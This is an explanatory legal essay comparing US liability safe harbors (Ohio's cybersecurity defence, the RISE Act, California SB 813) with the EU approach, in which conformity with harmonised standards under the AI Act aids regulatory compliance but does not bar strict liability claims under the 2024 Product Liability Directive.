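# Presumption of conformity and product liability for AI in the EU, compared with liability safe harbors

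## Safe harbors, and the EU's separation of market access from compensation

Standards bodies publish technical standards that describe how to build a product safely. In the European Union, building an AI system to the right standard helps a company satisfy the authorities that enforce the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, but a person hurt by the system can still sue the company. Some American laws and bills instead let compliance weaken or defeat the injured person's claim.

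A safe harbor is a rule that bars or limits liability for a party that meets stated conditions, such as following a named standard. Safe harbors differ in strength. Under full immunity, the claim fails once the conditions are met, even if the defendant was careless. Under an affirmative defence, the defendant must plead and prove that it met the conditions, but if it does, it wins even if the claimant has proved everything else. Under a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, which is weaker, the court starts by assuming that the defendant was careful, but the claimant can overturn that assumption with evidence.

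The label is only a rough guide to how much protection a company gets, which depends largely on how hard the conditions are to meet and which claims the rule covers.

### Ohio, Congress and California

Ohio has had a safe harbor since 2018, for data security rather than AI. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a business has an affirmative defence to tort claims (claims for civil wrongs such as negligence) alleging that inadequate security controls led to a data breach. To qualify, the business must have a written cybersecurity programme, comply with it, and keep it in reasonable conformity with a recognised framework. The frameworks named in the statute include the one published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US federal standards agency, and the ISO/IEC 27000 family of international standards. What counts as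 an adequate programme depends on the size of the business, the sensitivity of its data and its resources. When the publisher of a framework issues a final revision, the business has one year to conform to it.

This defence is narrow and does not cover claims for breach of contract. Adopting a framework on paper is not enough, because the business must show that it complied with its own programme. That may be difficult for a company that has just lost its customers' data.

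A bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, would go further and grant developers immunity for errors that an AI product makes while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or a lawyer, uses it to serve a client. The conditions are mostly about disclosure. Before deployment, the developer must publish a model card, which describes the product's training data, evaluation, performance and limits, and a model specification, which contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour. It must also give professionals clear documentation of known failure modes. The developer must update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a material new failure mode. If it misses an update, it loses immunity for later harm that the missed update causes.

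The immunity would remove developers' liability for ordinary negligence, but not for recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud. The bill's definition of "error" includes false or incomplete outputs that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm, which is close to what negligence law already covers. The injured client could still sue the professional. The Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis, in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), stressed that professionals must still verify what the system produces and stand behind their advice, so the bill is not "blanket immunity". That is fair, but it leaves the professional liable for a defect that the developer was better placed to find.

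As of April 2026, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (FYI, 2025), an entry in the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, listed no co-sponsors and no action since the bill's introduction on 12 June 2025. The bill's start date, 1 December 2025, had already passed.

California's SB 813 was at first more generous than either, but it became law without a safe harbor. Under the March 2025 version, the state's Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. A certificate in force at the time of the injury would have been an affirmative defence to claims for personal injury and property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), an analysis of the bill, described the result as near total immunity. Ohio's safe harbor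 is also an affirmative defence, but a certificate is far easier to prove than a well-run security programme, and California's defence would have covered companies that deploy the product as well as the developer. The committee gave the example of a company that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems, and sends its vehicles onto public streets anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the family could have recovered from neither the company nor the developer.

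In response, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care. It would have protected only developers, and a claimant could have overcome it with admissible evidence to the contrary. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which lists the bill's successive versions, shows that the presumption disappeared within a year, when the bill changed from a certification scheme into one for designating expert auditors. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) dates that change to 5 January 2026.

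Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final text of SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The scheme is voluntary. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in AI risk. If someone later sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the scheme is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The developer can put the audit in evidence, and the claimant can argue that it missed the problem. The Consumer Attorneys of California, a lawyers' association that opposed the original bill, said courts already treated compliance with industry standards in roughly this way.

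### The arguments for and against

Supporters of safe harbors care most about predictability. Under negligence law, a court decides whether the defendant took reasonable care after the accident, perhaps years after the developer made the design choice at issue. With a new technology, there are few earlier judgments to go by. A safe harbor fixes the test in advance, so a company and its insurer can work out what compliance costs and what it is worth. According to the findings in the U.S. Senate bill, uncertainty about liability has slowed the use of AI in professional services. The Reason Foundation, in *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, likewise praised California's certification model as a predictable framework but cautioned lawmakers about who would do the certifying.

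Legislatures can also offer protection from lawsuits as a reward for adopting a voluntary standard, at no direct cost to the public budget. Ohio uses it to encourage better security without requiring any business to adopt a particular framework. The RISE Act would use it to get developers to publish documents they might otherwise keep private.

Immunity leaves some injured people without compensation, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee objected that it makes them absorb losses for which they are not responsible. The committee also expected safety to suffer, because a developer with a certificate would have little financial reason to look for dangers beyond the certifier's checklist. A company deploying a certified product might even prefer not to look, since knowledge of a danger could help to prove intentional misconduct. Certifiers that compete for developers' business also have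 a reason to be lenient. These are predictions based on incentives, not findings from a scheme in operation, but they follow quite directly from how the original bill tied protection to the certificate.

Standards may also lag behind products. Ohio's one-year grace period lets a business keep its defence while its programme still follows a superseded framework. The problem is greater for AI, because many areas do not yet have a settled method to standardise. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, point out that the same model can give different outputs to the same input, that benchmarks often reward superficial pattern matching, and that developers keep updating models after release, so a single evaluation at launch is not enough. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations made a similar complaint about auditing, calling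 the system for auditing AI "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). They were opposing a bill on AI auditors and had reason to emphasise the gap, but Bisconti and Galisai, who want standards to succeed, also describe evaluation practice as immature.

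Much of the disagreement depends on the quality of the standard. If the standard requires everything a careful developer would do, a safe harbor takes little away from claimants who would have had to prove carelessness anyway, because most of their claims against a compliant developer would fail. If it requires less, the safe harbor defeats claims that would have succeeded, and the victims bear the loss.

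### The EU's two tracks

EU law treats the sale of a product separately from compensation for the harm it causes, and does not make compensation depend on the standard in this way. Product safety law sets the conditions a product must meet before a company may sell it, and public authorities enforce those conditions, with recalls if necessary. Courts apply liability law to determine who pays for harm, but only after the harm has occurred and a victim has brought a claim.

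In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer sells an insulin pump whose AI software sets the dose. Before sale, it follows the relevant standards, completes the required checks and prepares a compliance file for the authorities, which may well satisfy them. A patient then receives a dangerous overdose and sues. The court has to decide whether this pump was defective and whether the defect caused the injury, and the authorities' acceptance of the file settles neither question. The manufacturer may owe the patient damages even if it did everything safety law required before sale.

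The safety track follows the New Legislative Framework, a common model for product rules that the EU set out in a 2008 decision. Legislation states the essential requirements in general terms, and technical standards supply the detail. A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body, such as CEN or CENELEC, writes at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, to support a particular law. The maker shows that the product meets the requirements through a conformity assessment. Bisconti and Galisai explain that this can range from the maker's own internal checks to full quality assurance with an outside body. The AI Act applies this model to high-risk AI systems, those in the uses or products for which it sets its main safety requirements. The duty to show conformity falls mainly on the provider, the Act's term for whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it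 developed, and markets it under their own name. Article 40 of the Act gives systems that follow a harmonised standard a presumption of conformity, once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal.

Liability is mainly divided into strict and fault-based liability. Strict liability does not require proof that the defendant was careless. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, imposes strict liability. The claimant must prove the damage, the product's defectiveness and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. The directive's preamble calls liability without fault the "sole means" of fairly sharing out the risks of modern technological production. Fault-based liability requires the claimant to prove that the defendant breached a duty, usually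 by carelessness. The directive leaves fault-based and contractual claims to national law. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have eased some fault-based claims, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

California's abandoned presumption of due care would not protect a developer from a strict liability claim, because such a claim does not depend on whether the developer took care. To provide that protection, a legislature would have to bar the claim or declare that a product meeting the standard cannot be defective. Either rule would take more from victims than a safe harbor does in negligence law, since even an excellent standard would block claims that strict liability is meant to allow. An EU country could not copy Ohio's defence for these claims because, according to the directive's preamble, member states should not keep or introduce rules on matters within the directive's scope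 that are stricter or more lenient than its own.

EU legislators do use conditional exemptions from liability elsewhere. The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries, contains one, and recital 38 of the EU's product liability directive refers to it. The exemption protects an online platform that acts as a mere intermediary in a sale between a trader and a consumer. A platform can lose this protection if it presents the product in a way that would lead an average consumer to believe that the platform itself, or a trader under its control, is the supplier. The platform may then be liable as a distributor would be, but only if it also fails to promptly identify a responsible company established in the EU. A platform that manufactures or imports the product is liable like any other manufacturer or importer.

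The exemption thus depends on the platform's role in the sale, not on compliance with a technical standard. The European Parliament and the Council, which adopted both laws, referred to this exemption in a directive whose preamble also says that AI providers should count as manufacturers. They chose not to write a comparable exemption for providers that follow harmonised standards.

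## How following a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity

A standard can create the presumption of conformity only after the Commission has requested it, reviewed it and published its reference in the Official Journal.

### From request to citation

The European Commission begins by sending a standardisation request to one or more of the three recognised European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. It sent its first request on AI to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, and replaced it in June 2025 with a request numbered M/613. In its FAQ, the Commission lists ten subjects for the two bodies to cover: risk management, datasets, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

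JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards. Its experts come from industry, universities and civil society, and join through their national standards bodies. European Commission officials attend the meetings and comment on drafts, but they have no vote and write none of the text. The Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it can refuse to cite a standard that does not match the law but has no power over the technical content as such.

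Companies that follow a finished standard from CEN and CENELEC do not get a presumption of conformity until the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal. Commission staff first check the text against the Act and the original request. If they are satisfied, the Commission adopts a decision to publish the reference. A member state or the European Parliament can later object that the standard does not fully meet the legal requirements, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

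Well-known international standards must also go through this procedure. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, helps organisations set up a management system for AI, but the Commission considers its goals and definitions inconsistent with the AI Act's requirements and asked for a separate European standard. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 therefore gets no presumption of conformity under the Act. Ohio's data security law, by contrast, accepts the ISO/IEC 27000 family by name.

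### What changes for a provider facing an authority

Article 40(1) of the AI Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, requires authorities to presume that a high-risk AI system which conforms to a cited standard meets the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". Those requirements concern the system itself: its risk management, data, documentation, logging, instructions, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

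Because of that limit, a provider gains the presumption one requirement at a time. If it follows a cited standard on logging, the authority must presume that the logging is adequate, but the provider still has to prove that the system is accurate. A provider that follows only part of a standard gets the presumption for the requirements that part covers. Each cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to the articles of the Act, so the provider and the authority can both look up which requirements the presumption covers. The same limit applies outside AI. Under a checklist that the European Commission uses for citing harmonised standards, the presumption extends only to the requirements a standard "actually" covers.

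Suppose a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, doubts whether recruiters can properly oversee a program that ranks job applicants. Without a cited standard, the provider must explain its design and show that it satisfies the Act's general wording on human oversight. If the provider followed a cited standard on oversight, it only has to show that it did so. The authority must then prove that the system still doesn't meet the Act's requirements.

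A market surveillance authority can challenge the presumption in two ways. It can show that the provider did not follow the standard, so the presumption never arose. It can also show, perhaps by testing, that the system fails the legal requirement even though the provider followed the standard. Article 79 of the AI Act covers the second case by requiring an authority that finds a system non-compliant to indicate whether shortcomings in a harmonised standard are the reason. Article 82 lets an authority order corrective measures even for a system that complies with the Act, if it still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

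The presumption in Article 40 is rebuttable, and a provider uses it against a regulator. California's abandoned presumption of due care was also rebuttable, but a developer would have used it in court against the person it had injured.

### Common specifications, or the provider's own proof

Where no suitable standard exists, Article 41 lets the Commission write the technical rules itself, as "common specifications". A system that follows them gets the same presumption, with the same limit. The Commission can do this only if the standards bodies have fallen short, for example by refusing its request, missing the deadline or paying too little attention to fundamental rights. There must also be no cited standard on the point and none expected within a reasonable time. CEN and CENELEC have missed their deadlines, so the first condition looks easy to meet, but the second is harder while JTC 21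 is still producing drafts.

Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a provider may prove compliance in another way, but it must then show, requirement by requirement, that its design, tests and documents satisfy the Act. Common specifications are harder to depart from, because a provider that does not follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

### Conformity assessment and the CE marking

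Standards can also affect who checks the system before sale. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment or credit scoring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, whether or not it has followed a standard. But the provider of a biometric system, such as remote facial recognition, may do so only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out such assessments.

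AI systems in products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices and toys, are assessed through the procedure in that law. Some of these laws let a manufacturer skip the outside check if it has followed harmonised standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, keeps that option for products containing high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act. If these leave any requirement uncovered, the manufacturer can't skip the outside check, even if it has followed every standard available.

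After the assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, in which it takes responsibility for the system's compliance, and adds the CE marking itself. Often no outside body has examined the system, though a buyer might mistake the marking for a public authority's approval.

### EN 18286, the first cited standard

Only one standard, EN 18286:2026, had completed this path by October 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, published on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as setting requirements for a quality management system in organisations that provide AI systems, whatever their sector.

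Article 17 of the AI Act requires a provider to have a quality management system, which is a set of written policies and procedures covering matters such as design control, testing, data management, incident reporting and who is responsible for what. A provider that follows EN 18286 can show that it runs its development in an orderly way, but not that any particular system works well. In the recruitment example, the quality management files might record who tests the program for errors, how often, and who must approve a release. They would not establish how many errors are too many, or whether the program wrongly rejects women more often than men. The Commission's request lists accuracy, robustness and data quality as separate items, and a provider must still supply its own proof for those.

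The legal basis for a presumption about quality management is uncertain. For high-risk systems, Article 40(1) refers to the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 (Articles 8 to 15), but the quality management requirements are in Article 17, which is in Section 3. In its 2025 standardisation request, the European Commission described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, although it also asked for a standard on Article 17.

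The Digital Omnibus did not fully close the gap. It left Article 40(1) unchanged and added a paragraph to Article 40(2) that requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply jointly with the AI Act and other product laws. That paragraph mentions a "presumption of conformity" with the requirements and obligations in both Section 2 and Section 3. A provider can argue that the legislators must have thought such a presumption possible, and that the Commission would have had little reason to cite EN 18286 if citation had no effect. An authority could answer that the legislators were amending Article 40 and chose not to change the sentence that creates the presumption. The authority's reading fits the wording, but the provider's seems to fit the purpose of the system better. The dispute may matter little in practice, since a provider that follows a standard written for Article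 17 and cited by the Commission has strong evidence of compliance with or without a formal presumption.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Article 40 also allows a presumption for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. No provider can use it yet. As of October 2026, the Commission had not even requested a standard for these models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the service keeps up to date. The Commission instead points providers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document it has endorsed.

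Under Article 53 of the Act, a provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate that it meets its obligations until a harmonised standard is available. This is weaker than a presumption, because the Commission, which supervises these models, does not have to start by assuming that a signatory complies. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and confirms that they grant no presumption of conformity. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code by a formal legal act, leaving it to publish an assessment of whether the Code is adequate.

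Signing the Code still has advantages. A provider that doesn't sign must show that it complies by other adequate means, and the Commission must take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. The Commission would also find it awkward to argue that a provider broke the law by following a code the Commission had endorsed. For a signatory that follows the Code, the protection may therefore be closer to a presumption of conformity than the legal texts suggest.

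### Late standards and later deadlines

CEN and CENELEC were due to deliver the high-risk standards by April 2025, but they missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. They adopted their first standard three weeks before the high-risk duties were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, so companies would have had to comply without the technical detail meant to explain how.

The European Union responded by postponing the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other safety laws. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus cites late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons. The new dates are fixed, so companies could face the same problem again if the remaining standards are delayed further. Article 40 has applied since 2 August 2026, so a provider can already prepare to claim a presumption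 of conformity with duties that do not yet bind it.

If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The provider can keep selling new units of the same type and model without triggering these rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

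### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates business lobbying in Brussels, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting and that the public cannot find out who the experts work for. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients, and open up minutes and working papers. The group relied on *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 judgment in which the EU Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal forms part of EU law, and argued that the drafting should therefore meet the openness requirements that apply to other EU law.

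The European Commission (2025) had already told the group that organisations with expertise in fundamental rights, including the European Trade Union Confederation and the children's rights organisation 5Rights, took part in the AI work far more than in standards for other products. In its later reply to the Ombudsman, it accepted a duty of "detailed monitoring" but described standardisation as a private activity driven by the market and by consensus. It said that seven of its officials followed JTC 21 and that about a dozen had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. But when the group asked for documents showing the experts' affiliations, the responsible department said it had none. The Commission can check a draft against the Act without knowing who employs the experts, but it cannot easily judge whether one industry has steered the committee.

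The European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission, concluding that it had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. She also stressed that transparency is important for measures that play such a large part in applying EU law. On 27 November 2026, she asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

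The critics have a point, because if a standard were weak, regulators would have to prove that systems built to it are unsafe. The consequences would be worse if meeting the standard also determined whether victims could recover damages, as certification by a private body would have under California's original bill.

### Where the presumption stops

Under Recital 9 in the AI Act's preamble, the rights and remedies that EU law gives to people harmed by AI systems, including compensation under the 1985 Product Liability Directive, "remain unaffected and fully applicable". The 2024 directive replaces the 1985 one, and references to the old directive count as references to the new one. A recital does not create rights by itself, but courts use it to interpret the Act. Article 40(1) is consistent with Recital 9, since it creates a presumption about the Act's own requirements and does not mention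 damages.

EU legislators can give a standard effect under a second law, as the Digital Omnibus does for machinery. Until that sector has its own AI standards, AI systems in machines also benefit from a presumption of conformity under the machinery regulation if they follow the AI Act's standards. The legislators wrote no equivalent rule for compensation claims.

Recital 9 deals with rights under EU law, but many claims rest on national law. *James Elliott Construction* is the closest authority on those claims. An Irish builder bought crushed stone for a youth centre in Dublin, and the floors and ceilings later cracked. The builder sued the supplier, Irish Asphalt, relying partly on Irish sales law, which requires goods to be of merchantable quality and fit for their purpose. The stone came under a harmonised standard, and under the EU's construction products directive, products made to such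 a standard were presumed fit for use. The Irish Supreme Court asked whether that presumption bound it.

The Court of Justice held that a national court assessing merchantable quality or fitness for purpose under general sales law is not bound by the presumption of fitness that comes from following a harmonised standard. It also held that, in a private contract dispute of this kind, the standard does not bind the national court on how or when the product's conformity with the contract must be established. The Court reasoned that the directive existed to remove barriers to trade, not to harmonise the law of sales contracts.

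The case concerned a contract and an older law on building materials, so it does not strictly decide what happens when someone sues over an AI system. But the AI Act's presumption has the same regulatory function, and the Court is unlikely to give it more force in a private claim when nothing in the Act says to do so. Under the judgment, a judge may still treat compliance with a standard as evidence that a product was sound, but may find for the claimant anyway.

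## How the revised Product Liability Directive treats software that met the standard

*James Elliott* was a contract case. For strict liability claims, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), requires courts to consider the safety rules that applied to the product. But a manufacturer cannot defeat a claim just by showing that it followed those rules.

Suppose a hospital uses AI software for triage, or ranking emergency patients by urgency. The software's provider follows EN 18286, the standard on quality management, and has the records to prove it. The software ranks a patient with a serious infection too low. She is treated hours late and suffers a lasting injury that costs her €200,000. She sues the provider.

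### Bringing the claim

Article 4 of the directive defines software as a product, settling a long dispute among lawyers over its status under the 1985 directive. Under recital 13, this applies whether the hospital installed the triage software on its own computers or uses it through the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The recital does not treat information, such as the contents of an e-book, as a product. The provider might argue that a wrong ranking is just bad information, but ranking patients is what the software does, and the recital accepts that software can cause damage "through its execution". Software and information may be harder to distinguish when a chatbot gives poor medical advice.

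The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes code in an open repository cannot be sued under it. A company that gives software away as part of its business can be. So can a company that supplies software in exchange for personal data, unless it uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. If the triage provider built a volunteer's code into its product, the patient can sue the provider over a defect in that code.

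She can also sue the maker of a commercial component, such as an AI model built into the triage software, if a defect in the component made the software defective. Each company is then liable to her for the whole loss. The component maker is not liable if the defect came from the triage provider's design or instructions. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, she can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. The hospital is not a manufacturer merely because it uses the software, but it becomes one if it develops its own system, or substantially modifies someone else's without the maker's consent and puts it into service.

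Article 6 covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for work, and loss of data, unless the data is used for work at all. The patient can recover all financial losses from her injury, such as medical costs and lost earnings, but compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. Germany's old act capped a manufacturer's total liability for personal injury. The German government's bill to carry out the directive, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), removes that cap.

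The patient must then show that the software was defective. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or the safety that EU or national law requires. Software can therefore meet every legal requirement and still be defective. The court asks what level of safety the public at large is entitled to expect, which is particularly high for products such as life-sustaining medical devices.

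Article 7 also lists circumstances the court must consider, including the product's design and instructions, its foreseeable uses, any recall, and its ability to keep learning after sale. According to recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, according to recital 31. The RISE Act in the U.S. Senate takes nearly the opposite approach, since it would grant developers immunity largely in return for documenting how their products fail.

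The patient cannot see how the software works, so Article 9 gives her a right to evidence from the provider. Once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can also protect trade secrets and require the provider to present technical material in an understandable form. The provider's use of EN 18286 may even help the patient, because orderly records of tests and release decisions could show that the software ranked some patients badly before it went on sale.

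The burden of proof is hers, but Article 10 requires the court to presume a defect in three situations:

- The provider fails to disclose the evidence it owes her.
- She shows that the software breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered.
- She shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

If a claimant establishes a defect and her injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must presume that the defect caused the injury.

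In complex cases where proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, the patient only needs to show that a defect, or its causal link to her injury, is likely. The European Union gives machine learning as an example of such complexity in recital 48, and says that a claimant need not explain an AI system's particular characteristics to benefit from this rule. The law firm Freshfields, in *Product Risks Today* (2026), calls the result a de facto reversal of the burden of proof. That goes a little too far, because the patient must still persuade the court that her version is likely. The provider can rebut all of these presumptions, and it can also dispute that proof was excessively difficult.

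### Breach and compliance

Under Article 10, if the patient proves that the software breached a relevant safety requirement, the court must presume that it was defective, and the provider has to prove otherwise. The provider gets no matching presumption for proving that its software met every safety requirement. Under Article 7(2)(f), those requirements are one of several circumstances the court considers when deciding whether the software was defective.

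The difference makes sense if safety requirements are a minimum. A product that falls below them is probably unsafe, but one that meets them may still have a danger that no rule covers.

It is less clear which breaches of the AI Act can trigger the presumption that a product is defective. Freshfields separates requirements for the product itself, such as accuracy, cybersecurity and training data quality, from duties about the provider's procedures, such as risk management and documentation. It doubts that breaching a procedural duty makes a product defective, since a badly documented system may still work well. But the same article later lists a missing risk management system as an example of a breach that could trigger the presumption. Reed Smith, another law firm, thinks gaps in the required technical documentation could trigger it too. Freshfields also classes human oversight as procedural,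 although the AI Act requires providers to design their systems so that people can oversee them.

Under Recital 46, courts should presume a defect if a product lacks the logging functions that the law requires. But logging is a feature of the product, so this example does not cover missing paperwork.

To trigger the presumption, the patient would have to prove a breach of the Act. Ignoring EN 18286 would not be enough by itself, because the standard is voluntary.

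The AI Act's presumption of conformity might help the provider resist such an argument. If the patient alleged a breach of the Act's accuracy requirement, a provider that had followed a cited standard on accuracy could argue that the court must presume compliance. *James Elliott*, a sales case, does not fully settle this point. The presumption may make little difference in practice, because the patient must already prove the breach, and proving it also rebuts the presumption. If she fails, she can still try to prove the defect in another way.

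### How much compliance can still help

Some writers expect compliance to carry great weight. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), discussing the proposed directive, predicted that claims over systems built to harmonised standards would become "much more difficult, if not impossible", because courts must take safety requirements into account. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a legal guide, calls compliance with product safety rules the "frontline defence" in a liability claim. According to *AI at work* (2021), German law already counts compliance with technical standards in a manufacturer's favour through tests such as the "generally accepted rules of technology".

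Compliance will often help the defendant, but the directive does not rule out liability. Even when a court must take a requirement into account, it may still decide that a product that met the requirement was unsafe.

How well a standard protects the provider will probably depend largely on how closely it matches the danger. If a future standard set a maximum error rate for triage software and explained how to measure it, a court might well accept that the public could expect no better than software that passed. The patient would also find it harder to show that a defect was likely, which she must do to benefit from the rule for complex cases. EN 18286 offers the provider much less protection because it sets no limit on how often triage software may be wrong.

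### When compliance causes the defect

Article 11 lists the defences, which the defendant must prove. Under Article 11(1)(d), a manufacturer is not liable if the defect "is due to compliance of the product with legal requirements". Under recital 49, compliance must be "precisely the reason" for the defect. The German government explained its own version of the defence in the same way.

If a law prohibited triage software from using a patient's age, and the software underrated the urgency of an elderly patient's case for that reason, the provider could use the defence, because it had no lawful way to avoid the defect. It could not use the defence if the software complied with the law but made mistakes because of poor training data.

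*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* described the proposed defence as covering compliance with "mandatory regulations". The final text refers to "legal requirements", so a provider could argue that a harmonised standard counts as one. The legislators wrote "mandatory" when dealing with breaches in Article 10, so its absence from the defence in Article 11 may be deliberate. *James Elliott* also supports the argument, since it held that a cited harmonised standard forms part of EU law. A provider that departs from the standard loses the presumption of conformity, which puts it under pressure to follow the standard even where it has doubts.

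Although providers are under pressure to follow harmonised standards, the standards are voluntary, so the law never forces a provider to adopt a dangerous design. This is the stronger argument because it fits the reason for the defence, and because a standard can be part of EU law without being compulsory. The Commission's common specifications are a closer case because they are harder to depart from, but they still leave the provider a choice.

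Even if a court allowed a defence based on compliance with a standard, the provider would have to show that the standard caused the defect. EN 18286 does not specify how to rank patients, so it would be very hard to show that it caused a wrong ranking.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Article 11(1)(e), the development-risk defence, protects a manufacturer that proves the defect could not have been discovered given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. Under recital 52, the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company knew. Compliance with a standard is therefore weak evidence that a defect was undiscoverable, because researchers may have described the danger long before a standards committee agreed on how to deal with it.

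The defence is narrower for software because the relevant period can last long after sale. A manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply updates, itself or through someone else. The German federal government concluded that such a manufacturer must follow developments in science and fix defects that become discoverable later. Suppose the provider sells the triage software in 2027, and in 2028 researchers find that models of this type underrate infections in older people. If the provider could have fixed the problem but did not, and the software injures someone in 2029, the provider cannot rely on what was known in 2027.

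A manufacturer can also normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after sale. Article 11(2) removes that defence if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. If the hospital fails to install an update that the provider supplied, recital 51 treats that failure as beyond the provider's control.

AI providers may argue that nobody could have predicted one mistake by a complex model. Whether this argument succeeds depends on how courts describe the defect. One wrong ranking may have been unpredictable, but testing could well have revealed a tendency to underrate certain patients. Recital 32, on unexpected behaviour, suggests that courts should look at the tendency.

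Article 18 lets member states withdraw the development-risk defence, which can only help claimants. They can keep existing rules that withdraw the defence if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They can also introduce new ones, but only for specific categories of product, and the rules must be in the public interest and proportionate to their aim. Before introducing one, a state must notify the Commission and wait up to six months for its opinion. Germany's bill withdraws the defence for certain genetically modified products, but not for AI.

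### Why member states cannot add a safe harbor

The preamble's ban on stricter or more lenient national rules is binding under Article 3, except where the directive allows such rules. Article 15 prevents contracts and national law from limiting or excluding liability towards the injured person. Recital 56 gives a financial ceiling as an example of a forbidden limit. A full safe harbor would remove the whole claim, so national law cannot provide one either.

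A weaker rule might presume that software built to a standard was not defective unless the claimant proved otherwise. It would still allow liability, but it would change the balance of proof in Article 10 and so very probably breach Article 3. Because a national parliament could not introduce either rule alone, the EU's legislators would have to amend the directive.

### What happens to the €200,000

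If the triage patient proves that the software was defective and that the defect caused her injury, the provider owes her the full €200,000, however careful the provider was. Under a full safe harbor for providers that follow EN 18286, the provider would owe her nothing on the same evidence. She might still sue the hospital, but would probably have to prove that its staff were careless.

Under Article 13, the provider would owe the patient the same amount even if a nurse had also missed obvious symptoms. National law may let the provider recover part of that amount from the hospital.

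The patient could still lose under the directive. All triage involves some errors, and a court might decide that software that makes fewer errors than experienced nurses is as safe as the public can expect. She would then recover nothing from the provider under either system, but under the directive the court would at least have examined the software's safety.

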